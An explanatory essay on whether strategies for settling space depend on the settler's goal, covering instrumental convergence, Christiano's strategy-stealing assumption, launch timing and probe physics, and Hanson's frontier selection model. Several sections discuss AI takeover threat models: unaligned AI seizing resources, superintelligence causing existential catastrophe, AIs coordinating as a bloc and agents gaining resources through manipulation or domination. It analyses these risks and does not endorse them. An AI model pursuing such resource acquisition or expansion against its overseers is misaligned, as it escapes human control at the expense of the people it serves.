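# Are strategies for settling space the same for any goal?

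## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the best way to settle space depends on the settler's goal. Suppose two agents can send spacecraft to other stars, and one wants as many paperclips as possible to exist while the other wants as many happy lives as possible. Both need matter and energy, nearly all of which lies outside the solar system, and either could lose resources to a rival that reaches them first. On one view, the two would therefore behave alike for a very long time. They would launch early, travel as fast as they could and claim every star system in range. Their different goals would affect their behavior only at the last step, when they used what they had claimed to make paperclips or homes.

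Others think the goals would affect behaviour much sooner. The agent that cares about happy lives might wait for better ships, turn down a gamble that could destroy everything, or leave an inhabited planet alone, while the paperclip agent might do none of these. If goals make no difference until the end, a civilisation's decent values don't put it at a disadvantage in the contest for the universe. If they matter earlier, the contest favours some goals over others.

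### From a chess robot to self-replicating probes

The argument was first made about machines in general. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies one of these tendencies to space. The paper starts with a robot whose only aim is to win chess games against good players. The robot wants computing power, which helps it choose moves, and money, which buys it chess books and tutors. It wants both soon, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Since most resources are ultimately in space, the robot has a reason to explore and to be the first to arrive in any region. It also has a reason to spread copies of itself around, since damage is usually local.

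The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, including survival, better technology and more resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the thesis directly to space settlement.

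Bostrom's case depends on the probe, a self-replicating spacecraft that uses local material where it lands to build industry and more probes. He uses the older name, von Neumann probe. Each new probe leaves for another star and repeats the process, so whoever starts the expansion only has to build and launch the first one that works. An agent therefore doesn't need to want space very much to have a reason to expand. Bostrom imagines one that cares only about its home planet. It would still have a use for distant resources, which could provide computers to work out the best use of the planet and ever stronger defences around it. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it and had nothing better to do.

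In Bostrom's picture, the result is a ball of infrastructure centred on the home planet and growing at some fraction of the speed of light. Its outer edge is the frontier. Where galaxies are spread evenly, the frontier's area and the rate at which new resources come in both grow with the square of time. Inside the Milky Way, which is roughly a disc, the rate grows only in proportion to time, and between galaxies resources come in spikes. Growth eventually stops because the universe's accelerating expansion carries remote galaxies permanently out of range. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach. It shrinks over time, whatever anyone wants to do with it.

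Bostrom argues in a footnote that the argument also holds for impatient agents, up to a constant factor. Suppose an agent discounts the future at a rate *r*, so that anything arriving at time *t* is worth only e^(−*rt*) of its undiscounted value. The resources that a probe brings in 100 million years from now are then worth almost nothing today, but the resources spent on sending it, also 100 million years from now, are discounted by the same factor, so the ratio of gain to expense stays the same. The constant factor matters a lot for a very impatient agent, because a probe uses resources at launch and returns nothing until it arrives. At 1 percent a year, a star system that takes a thousand years to reach is worth about one part in 22,000 of its undiscounted value when the probe leaves. Probes may need few enough resources to justify the launch anyway, but convergence alone doesn't establish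 that. Bostrom also lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why a superintelligence might decline to develop a technology.

Bostrom also limits the claim in two ways. First, it applies to a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Among agents of similar power, expansion may not be worthwhile, and a late starter may find nothing left to take. He says nobody yet fully understands these strategic complications. Second, even for a singleton, he claims to predict only the intermediate aims, not the particular actions. He repeats the argument, including the part about probes, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he uses it to support the larger claim that the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe.

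Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the resource argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there, and it cannot act in distant regions until it has used the resources needed to reach them. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state there gives it the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that uses some resources, then returns them all along with new ones, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them.

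Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with any plan in which the agent gets nothing out of a region to which it is indifferent, and add a cheap lunch there that uses only resources the plan left idle. They prove that the new plan is feasible and does at least as well as the old one. So indifference gives the agent no reason to leave the region alone, and the agent has a reason to move in as soon as the extra resources make a better action possible somewhere else.

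The theorem is easy, by the paper's own account, and most of the interest is in its assumptions. Utility depends only on final states, so the agent has no preference about what it does along the way. Each region changes according to its own state and the agent's action there, with no opponent choosing countermoves. These are exactly where one would expect a goal to affect how an agent settles space.

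In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes even the starting point, using decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires, but has no more than an even chance of seeking resources. An obvious reply is that taking a resource, unlike an option drawn at random, improves the agent's position for later choices. The disagreement matters less for space settlement, which concerns expansionist agents, meaning agents that can use ever more resources and are able to get them. Whether most possible minds are like that is a separate question.

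### Three claims

"Any goal leads to the same expansion" can mean at least three things:

- Every expansionist agent wants more resources.
- Every expansionist agent would take the same actions to get them.
- Every expansionist agent, given the same start, would end with the same share.

The claim about wants is nearly true by definition, and it is the one the arguments above support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the situation to playing chess against a program much better than you, where you can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move.

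The claim about actions is much stronger. Omohundro expects an agent to obtain resources that others already hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", a list that covers most of the ways two conquerors could differ. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent cooperates only while cooperation yields more than force would. An agent that values the people it trades with will set a different threshold for using force.

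Actions don't determine shares either. Two agents can do the same things and end up with very different shares because one began earlier or with more resources. They can also do different things and end up with equal shares, if the differences use few resources. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested another possibility, that agents begin with varied habits and the race selects for one kind at the frontier. The best-known argument on this subject is about shares.

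### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *The strategy-stealing assumption* as paulfchristiano (2019). He was worried about influence on Earth. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. If that holds, humans can expect about 99 percent of the universe's resources to go to things humans like. "Stealing" here means copying a rival's strategy while keeping one's own goal.

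The word "flexible" connects the assumption to settling space. A paperclip maker knows from the beginning what it will use its galaxies for. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so to keep up, they must be able to claim resources first and decide how to use them later.

Christiano reasons that the long-run outcome depends on what is physically achievable and on how much weight different preferences carry. He thinks present choices hardly affect what is achievable, because that depends on distant stars. Settling space faster would bring in more resources, but he treats this effect as small because our decisions move the date of colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. That leaves relative weight, much of which comes from holding resources. Strategies for gaining resources look easy to copy, since an aligned AI can do what an unaligned one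 does and put the proceeds into a different bank account. Other strategies are harder to copy. An agent might get ahead by working with people who share its values, and only someone whose values are at least as common can do the same, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse.

Christiano said there was no clean argument for the assumption but offered it as a plausible default. He concluded that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it fails. In the comments he explained that he meant it as a premise for other arguments, of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this way of building AI turns out all right". That premise gave alignment researchers an easier goal, since an AI would only have to let its users keep pace. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in those comments, doubted that keeping pace would get people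 most of what they really want. Christiano also remarked that a large human majority wouldn't have to copy anybody, because it could stop the minority. Citing the essay for the view that all goals call for the same settlement of space goes well beyond what he wrote.

### What has a proof and what doesn't

Christiano took the 99 percent figure from a theorem by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player receives a share of zero or more, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else.

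Suppose a minority of *m* players adopts some strategy, and the majority is large enough to form *k* groups of *m*. Each group copies the minority's strategy, making any random choices independently. By symmetry, all *k* + 1 groups expect the same share. The minority therefore expects at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the total, and the majority expects the rest. With 99 groups against one, the majority expects at least 99 percent.

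The guaranteed share rises in steps as a coalition grows. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can form only one group as large as its 40 percent opposition, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total, and a commenter argued that no higher guarantee is possible in general. The theorem does not protect a small party with unusual goals. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the players who chose the most popular action split everything. A majority can pick an action at random, have all its members choose it, and leave outsiders with almost nothing.

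Everything above assumes a constant-sum game, in which the total is fixed and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A race for the universe isn't obviously like that. Resources spent on winning are gone when the race ends, a prospect Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Galaxies slip out of range while the parties wait or negotiate, and a war could wreck what they were fighting over. If the total can shrink, it matters which parties mind the loss, and that depends on what each one wants. Christiano himself gives a clear example. If 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 percent can't copy the threat.

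The other conditions don't fit space well either. To copy the rival's strategy, the majority needs to know something about it, but a settler in another galaxy learns of a launch only when the light arrives, and a fast probe will arrive soon after. Taylor also points out that the right way to gain resources depends on one's own circumstances, such as location. The majority therefore has to copy a rule for turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how to infer such a rule from somebody else's behaviour.

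### Christiano's list of failures

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail. He considers AI alignment the most important. If smart machines inevitably want paperclips, then "build a very smart machine" is a good plan only for someone who wants paperclips. It may also be easier to build effective institutions around some aims than others. Agents with simple, explicit values may find it easier to pool their efforts, so that the AIs act as one bloc while humans can't form 99 blocs to match. He thinks people could manage this last problem, for instance by using lotteries to concentrate influence.

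Several items concern the people whose values are supposed to win. Values drift from one generation to the next. Humans need air and food and can catch an engineered plague, so a rival without these weaknesses can threaten them. If an AI's instructions come down to "whatever this person wants", an opponent can manipulate the person, and some ideologies may persuade people more easily than others. These dangers arise mostly before launch, although a settler that must keep living people safe still has to protect them afterwards. He also mentions that many civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, but sees no obvious way for that to break the assumption.

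The remaining three bear directly on a race through space. The threat by the 1 percent is an example of what Christiano calls value-sensitive bargaining. He has no firm view of how serious it is, but can imagine it being a big deal. Recklessness is the advantage of an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives, and can therefore use productive but dangerous methods that a careful agent has to refuse. He judged this advantage minor because causing extinction deliberately looks much easier than causing it by accident, though he said this depends on technology and could change.

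The last is that people want other things besides influence over the far future. If an AI with 1 percent of resources invests everything in the future and humans invest a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI's share of the total invested is about 9 percent (1 out of 10.9, though Christiano says 10). He treats this as a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers. He is less comfortable about scruples over how to acquire resources, since an agent without them could pull ahead. If the scruples are strong, the assumption probably fails unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous.

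### The decisions an expansion involves

Whether two agents would take the same actions is too coarse a question to answer all at once. An expansion involves at least seven choices, and a goal might affect some and leave others untouched:

1. When to launch, given that waiting may bring better ships while galaxies leave the reachable universe.
2. How fast to fly, given that speed costs energy.
3. How much to spend on beating rivals, when the spending comes out of the prize.
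4. What risks to take, including risks to the settler's own survival.
5. How to treat others: competing settlers, alien civilisations, and planets with only simple life.
6. What to do with the resources, and whether that can wait until the race is over, especially against a locust, an agent that values expansion or consumption itself and has no further use for what it takes.
7. What to agree with other parties before anyone launches.

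## When to launch and how fast to fly without a rival

An agent alone in the universe can choose when to launch and how fast to fly without worrying that a rival will arrive first. Its choice depends only on physics and its own goals, so if two such agents choose differently, the likely reason is that their goals differ.

### What a year of delay costs

The reachable universe shrinks as the expansion of space speeds up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) calculates how fast it shrinks, assuming the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration. He uses today's distances, before any further expansion. A light signal sent now can eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years from Earth. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that radius, which shrinks by roughly one light year per year. Because volume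 is proportional to the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

Delaying launch by a million years reduces the number of galaxies in range by about 0.02 percent, a delay of 100 million years by about 2 percent, and a delay of a billion years by about 20 percent. After some 150 billion years, only the Local Group is still in range, the 55 galaxies (including ours) that gravity holds together. These percentages are nearly the same for ships at any speed from 2 percent of light speed upwards.

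Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really", because the relative loss is what matters. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for the same reason. Even if three galaxies are an enormous loss however many remain, a delay can also save galaxies. If one more year of preparation raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, it saves about as many galaxies, on average, as it loses. Ord sets the same bar for improvements in speed, but that bar could be lower. Volume also grows with the cube of speed, so a gain of one part in 16.5 billion is enough. An agent that wants galaxies should still launch immediately if it has nothing to gain by waiting.

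The figures depend on dark energy staying constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. The estimates Ord cites are within about 10 percent of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 gives roughly the same outcome. Above −1/3, the acceleration stops and no galaxy ever goes out of range, although most matter may have decayed before a probe reached the furthest ones. Below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a patient strategy could be a mistake for any agent with long-term plans.

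### Six hours of sunlight

The earliest possible launch may be soon by cosmic standards. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens though they have had so much time to spread. If a civilisation can send probes to other galaxies with few resources, then aliens from millions of galaxies could have reached ours by now. To show that a civilisation can do this, they designed a launch that humanity might carry out. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help.

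"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a probe whose payload is a 30-gram replicator. The paper argues that this mass is not unreasonable, since an acorn can weigh a gram and grow into an oak, but it also includes calculations for a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980. The rest of the probe is for braking. A fission rocket can brake a 35-tonne probe from half the speed of light, a fusion rocket a 15-tonne probe from 80 percent, and an antimatter rocket a 5-kilogram probe from 99 percent. The probe carries no fuel for departure because an external magnetic gun or laser launches it.

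The energy comes from the Sun. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, dig up the planet, and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors that beam power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material and that it takes five years to turn ore into a working collector. Growth is exponential, and on these assumptions the robots use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that catches most of the Sun's light.

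In the fusion version, the launchers send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, which takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power and the launchers lose half of that, this takes six hours of the Sun's output. The antimatter version takes a little over two hours, even though it sends 40 probes to each of 4.1 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's. With 500-tonne replicators, the time rises to between 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. Each arriving probe then builds its own swarm and launches again, so two or three generations are enough to reach every star.

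Many of the details hardly matter, since collectors half as efficient would simply take longer and a different metal could come from a different planet. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weak points are rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust, and their formulas support this. A fission-powered probe needs a starting mass of 32 million tonnes to brake from 80 percent of light speed, but only 31 tonnes to brake from 50 percent. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of such grains. They estimate 31 for the most distant galaxies and round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the estimate would be 31¹⁰, or several hundred trillion, and they concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then become problematic.

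If the design works, it makes sense for nearly every goal to build the swarm first and launch probes afterwards. While the swarm is growing exponentially, a joule used on an early probe could instead have become thousands of joules a few decades later. The delay loses around a hundred galaxies. Once the swarm is built, an agent with linear value, for which twice the resources are worth twice as much, has almost no reason to hold back to save energy.

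### Speed and reach

A ship that always moves at a fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light does, so it can reach *f*³ of the volume light can reach. At a tenth of light speed, that is one part in a thousand. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, a ship may not escape the Milky Way.

The cube rule only works for a ship that keeps its speed up, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports a numerical calculation by Armstrong of how much range this loses. A probe launched at half the speed of light and left to coast can reach 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). If it stops every billion years, refuels from local material and gets back up to speed, it can reach 2.31 billion. With continuous re-acceleration it could reach 2.36 billion. The limit, for travel at light speed,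 is 4.71 billion parsecs, a little shorter than Ord's 16.5 billion light years because the calculations use different cosmological measurements.

Cubing those ratios gives the shares of the volume. The table adds two faster speeds, with single-launch distances from Armstrong and Sandberg.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Reach of one launch, billion parsecs | Volume from one launch | Volume with repeated boosts | Launch energy per kilogram (50% = 1) |
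|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24 | 2% | 13% | 1 |
| 80% | 2.33 | 12% | 51% | 4 |
| 99% | 4.09 | 65% | 97% | 39 |

A probe that travels at half the speed of light and keeps stopping to refuel covers slightly more volume than one that leaves at 80 percent of light speed and coasts. Stops add the most volume at around 80 percent of light speed and become less useful at extreme speeds. They take few resources, because only one probe, or enough to cover expected losses, has to set off again from each stop. The probes do need somewhere to stop, and Sandberg suggests intervals of around 100 million parsecs, the size of the great voids between galaxy clusters.

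Energy limits the speed too. Suppose an agent makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency. Sandberg shows that the probes can then travel at √(1 − *f*²) of light speed, which is 87 percent if half the mass goes into probes and 99.5 percent if a tenth does. More probes therefore means slower probes, but the agent can ease this tradeoff by settling nearby stars first and using their energy for the long trips. In Sandberg's example, a group whose ships can manage only 55 percent of light speed needs 361 years to reach a star 200 light years away. If it first spends a short time gathering resources around home and then travels there faster, it arrives after 214 years.

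Flying faster is worthwhile even without a rival, until dust and heat limit a probe's speed. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. The volume an agent has to harvest to reach such speeds is tiny compared with the volume it can then settle. So a patient agent with linear value will fly close to that limit whether it wants paperclips or people. An agent that wants only the Local Group has no such reason to hurry, since those galaxies will stay within reach.

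### Waiting for a faster ship

A later ship can overtake an earlier one. If a trip has length *L*, a ship that leaves now at speed *v*₁ arrives after *L*/*v*₁. One that leaves after a delay *d* at a higher speed *v*₂ arrives after *d* + *L*/*v*₂. Waiting gets the agent there sooner if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

Suppose an agent can send ships to a galaxy a billion light years away at half the speed of light today, or at 51 percent later. The trip takes 2 billion years at the lower speed and about 1.961 billion at the higher, so the faster ships arrive first if the wait for them is less than about 39 million years. For a star ten light years away, the wait would have to be less than five months. The agent might therefore send ships to nearby stars right away and hold back the intergalactic fleet.

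Sandberg's rule is for arriving early, and it ignores cosmic expansion. An agent that cares only how many galaxies it ends up with should use a different rule. Going from 50 to 51 percent of light speed increases its range by 2 percent, but the range shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year, so waiting about 320 million years cancels the gain. If the faster ship takes between 39 million and 320 million years to arrive, an agent that wants as many galaxies as possible should wait for it, while an agent that wants this particular galaxy soon should not, even if they agree on the physics.

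If a launch takes just a few hours of sunlight, a lone agent can send a slow fleet now and a faster one later to overtake it. Waiting only makes sense if the first launch uses up something scarce or does something the agent can't undo, such as spreading machines with flawed designs or instructions. The case for waiting then depends less on propulsion than on whether the agent is sure of what it is sending.

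### An impatient agent

Bostrom argues that discounting weakens the case for expansion by a constant factor. This factor depends on the length of one flight, and we can estimate it from Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers.

Sending two fusion probes takes about 4 × 10²¹ joules, counting losses in the launcher. A star like the Sun gives off about three trillion times that in a year. For an agent that values energy and discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the trip is therefore worthwhile if the flight takes no more than about 3,300 years, which is enough to travel roughly 2,700 light years at 80 percent of light speed. Expanding through the Milky Way by short hops is thus an excellent investment even for a rather impatient agent.

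An agent that discounts at 1 percent a year has no reason to fly directly to Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away and takes 3.1 million years to reach. A galaxy like ours gives off around 10²³ times the launch energy every year, but the agent divides that by e³¹,⁰⁰⁰. The trip is worth making only at discount rates below about 0.002 percent a year. Delaying the launch doesn't help, because the flight will be just as long next century. Unless stray stars between the galaxies can serve as stepping stones, this agent fills its own galaxy and never leaves. Even at light speed, reaching half the galaxies in range would take 30 billion years, so an impatient agent places almost no value on most of what attracts a patient one.

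Impatient settlers can still have reason to fly fast. Over a hundred light years, raising the speed from 50 to 80 percent of light speed saves 75 years, which doubles the value of the destination at a discount rate of 1 percent a year. Settlement also proceeds by short hops in Hanson's model of the frontier, where selection among colonies sets the launch date.

### Agents that want little, or want it near home

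Some agents would be nearly satisfied with what they could get close by, because their value rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Suppose an agent with *R* galaxies has value *R*/(*R* + 1). One galaxy gives it half the maximum value, and 20 billion bring it within one part in 20 billion of the maximum. Delaying launch for a billion years would lose it a fifth of those galaxies but lower its value by only about one part in 80 billion. It should wait if the delay would cut the risk of a disaster at launch by more than that. An agent with linear value should wait only if the delay would raise its chance of success by more than about a quarter.

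An agent whose wants are completely met, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, has no use for more energy, even at home, so it gives up nothing it values by launching. Very small considerations therefore decide whether it goes. If it thinks distant resources might make its paperclips slightly safer, it will launch. If it thinks replicating machines might come back in some altered form and take its paperclips, it will stay home, possibly forever.

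The agent that cares only about its home region is a harder case, because Bostrom gives computing power and stronger defences as reasons for it to expand. Without a rival, most of the need for defence disappears, but asteroids and supernovae are still threats. Armstrong and Sandberg give such disasters as a reason to spread out. Spreading out helps an agent that cares about its people or culture, which can live in many places, but does much less for one that cares about a particular planet.

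Distant resources also have to be useful at home. Ord points out that, even at light speed, we can reach a place and get anything back only if it is within about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable sphere. That leaves an eighth of the volume, some 2 billion galaxies. He adds that a computer needs less energy to erase information when it is cold, and the universe is cooling. Results from other galaxies would have to come back before expansion cuts those galaxies off, while space is still comparatively warm. He roughly estimates that a billion galaxies computing under that deadline might do only about as much as a single galaxy that waited 500 billion years. If that is right, an agent that needs the results at home has little use for distant computers and even less reason to hurry.

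An agent loses starlight while it waits. But stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, so an agent that can extract energy from matter more efficiently, for instance by dropping it into black holes, loses very little.

### Ten thousand years of reflection

Some agents don't yet know what they want to do with a universe. In talks about the future of humanity, Ord has used the name "the Long Reflection" for a period in which people would work this out before doing anything irreversible. If it takes 10,000 years, a patient agent with no rival loses 10,000 divided by 5.5 billion of the galaxies, or just under two parts in a million. That is about 36,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. Reflection is worth the delay if it improves the use of the remaining galaxies by more than about 0.0002 percent.

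Delaying launch to reflect is probably worthwhile for any agent in real doubt about its goals. A paperclip maker with no doubts gains nothing from reflection and should launch immediately. But with a discount rate of only 0.01 percent a year, 10,000 years of thought would reduce the expansion's value by 63 percent.

For the patient agent, danger at home is likely to matter more than receding galaxies. If a civilisation in a single solar system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being wiped out, its risk over 10,000 years is about 1 percent, more than 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. The obvious remedy is to settle a few neighbouring stars first and reflect there. An agent might even launch everything at once and finish reflecting while the probes are in flight, if it trusts them to follow instructions that arrive later.

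All of this assumes that nobody else is launching. In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk, *Can goodness compete?*, about whether good values are at a disadvantage in a contest with other values. A commenter on the transcript suggested that a race to launch probes could penalise people who want to reflect more, giving less cautious agents an advantage. Carlsmith lists a similar worry himself. He also says that carelessness is a failure of rationality and not strictly a matter of values. That seems right, since a paperclip maker unsure what counts as a paperclip would also want time to think. Still, people who care about getting ethics right probably have more to think about than most.

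The waiting rule shows roughly how large the penalty is. Suppose a rival leaves 10,000 years earlier at 98 percent of light speed, and the reflective agent uses the time to build ships that reach 99 percent. It overtakes the rival after about 970,000 light years. The rival reaches the Milky Way's stars first, but the reflective agent is first to Andromeda and nearly everything beyond. If both fleets already travel at the highest speed that dust and heat allow, the reflective agent never catches up. The rival arrives everywhere 10,000 years ahead, and if the first to arrive can hold a place, the reflective agent ends up with almost nothing.

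## Hanson's model of the settlement frontier

Robin Hanson considered a race in which thousands of generations of settlers compete, with different goals and no one to enforce rules. He asked which of them would still be in front after a very long time. The answer does not depend on any of them having worked out that going fast serves their goals.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) is about the search for alien civilizations, where Hanson thought astronomers relied too much on intuition about how advanced societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so only those least inclined to conquer the galaxy would settle much of it. Hanson instead used economics and tried to assume as little as possible about what settlers want.

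### Seeds and oases

Hanson models space as a desert dotted with oases, which are stars or other concentrations of useful matter. A seed, his word for a probe, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. After some years, the colony turns what it has built into new seeds and launches them toward oases further out. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way.

In Hanson's model, the first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, because an enforcer can't travel faster than the settlers. Values vary among settlers or change over the generations, and each colony is free to act on its own. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same designs. Hanson also treats settlers as neutral about risk, reasoning that losses average out over many separate seeds.

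The growth of a lineage from one generation to the next is then

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

- *R* is what a colony has available for seeds when it launches, after subtracting the cost of the launching equipment. It increases with the time *s* that the colony has spent growing.
- *C* is the cost of one more seed. It depends on the seed's speed *v* and its hardness, meaning how well it survives the trip.
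- *A* is the number of seeds a colony has to launch for one, on average, to survive a flight of length *x*.

So *R*/*C* seeds leave, and dividing by *A* gives the number that arrive. If *G* is 1, each colony replaces itself. The time from one landing to the next, *T*, is the growing time plus the flight time, *s* + *x*/*v*. A lineage covers a distance *x* every *T* years, so its average speed is *x*/*T*. Under Hanson's frontier condition, the settlers who stay in front are those whose choices give the greatest *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at least 1.

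The winners barely replace themselves because colonies can gain speed by having fewer surviving offspring. Suppose every colony at the front had ten. A colony that launched a little earlier, or aimed a little further out, might have only five, but its descendants would still multiply, and each generation would land slightly ahead of everyone else's. Eventually they would be numerous, and the old frontier would be behind them. Another lineage could then overtake them in the same way, and this could continue until no lineage could go faster without dying out. At that point *G* is 1.

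### A worked example

Hanson gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. All seeds fly at 80 percent of light speed, and half of those still flying are destroyed every 5 light years. A new colony needs 10 years to get started. It begins with one seed's worth of resources, which then double every year for 20 years. After that the best material runs out, and the colony's resources double only every five years.

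| Launch, years after landing | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Flight time (years) | Average speed of advance (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 50 | 62.5 | 61% |
| 30 | about 1 million | 100 | 125 | 65% |
| 40 | about 4 million | 110 | 137.5 | 62% |

The best time to launch is year 30, when growth slows. About a million seeds leave each oasis, and one succeeds. The frontier moves more slowly than the seeds because colonies spend time growing before they launch.

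A more prolific lineage also launches in year 30 but aims only 75 light years out. Thirty-two seeds survive from each colony, so after ten generations the lineage could in principle have 32¹⁰ colonies, thousands of times the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nearly all of those seeds would have nowhere to land. The lineage would also fall behind the one with a single survivor per generation, covering 750 light years in about 1,240 years while the other covers about 800.

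Seed hardness matters a great deal in this race. If the chance of loss per light year is constant, *A* grows exponentially with distance. Making seeds twice as hard halves the loss rate, which replaces *A* by its square root. Hanson finds that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are twice as hard again. In the example, frontier settlers should buy seeds that are twice as hard if this raises the price per seed less than about a thousandfold. If the price rises only tenfold, each hop can be 167 light years long and the frontier speeds up to 70 percent of light speed.

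### The settlers who fall behind

Small accidents in launch times and flight speeds add up, so most lineages drop behind the frontier. Many good oases there are already taken, so a seed may find its target occupied. Hanson derives that each generation behind the frontier stays longer at its oasis than the one before. If hardness is fixed, each also sends out more seeds at a lower speed. These settlers still have their ancestors' inherited urge to be in front, and they won't accept very slow growth. If a launch uses up whatever made an oasis grow quickly, anyone left there wants to leave as soon as possible.

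A wave of settlement could therefore pass through a region and leave most of it unused. In a mailing list reply, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) wrote that the wave uses up whatever supports fast growth from a landing to the next launch. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, a wave might leave plenty of asteroids and few comets. He thought this might explain why the sky looks untouched. The 1998 paper cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that local matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light.

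Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that slower settlers would arrive later and live on the leftovers. Hanson agreed, added that there might be a third and a fourth wave, and said that everything fills up eventually. His conclusion about unused regions therefore concerns how long they stay unused. Hanson concedes in the 1998 paper that leaving out slower waves, whose settlers might have quite different preferences, is perhaps its most serious gap.

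Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* filled in part of it. Hanson expects life at the frontier to be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few resources with colonists who give up the race and stay put. Those colonists would soon develop most of the nearby oases, and they could hold them because Hanson assumes that sending an invasion between stars takes far more resources than a developed oasis is worth.

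In the example, a lineage that leaves 1 percent of every colony's resources to people who stay falls only slightly behind. Its reach depends on the logarithm of the number of seeds, so each 100-light-year hop gets shorter by only 0.07 light years. When the frontier has crossed 100,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way, this lineage is 14 light years behind, or about a seventh of one hop. If accidents shift each landing by one light year either way, the random variation over a thousand hops is roughly 32 light years, enough to hide that gap. By contrast, a lineage that diverts 1 percent of its growth every year would be about 195 light years behind, because the loss compounds.

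Hanson says that the race selects "only weakly" against leaving people behind, so the habits of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary. This matters a lot for the question of goals, because nearly all the settled volume is eventually far behind the frontier. Selection might make the leading settlers much alike everywhere, but the regions behind them could still belong to people who want paperclips, happy lives or something else.

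### Who is in front, and why

In Hanson's model, the settlers at the frontier all move fast because slower ones fall behind. He does not claim that every settler ought to race, and writes that a personality might be "happy to lose such a race" because winning would require giving up too much.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's agents expand because they see that expansion serves their goals. Hanson's model doesn't require settlers to see this. Some may hurry because of a religious vow, others because of a copying error, and others after careful calculation, but they will all be at the front together if they launch and fly in the same way. So finding that settlers at the frontier all behave alike would be poor evidence that racing serves every goal.

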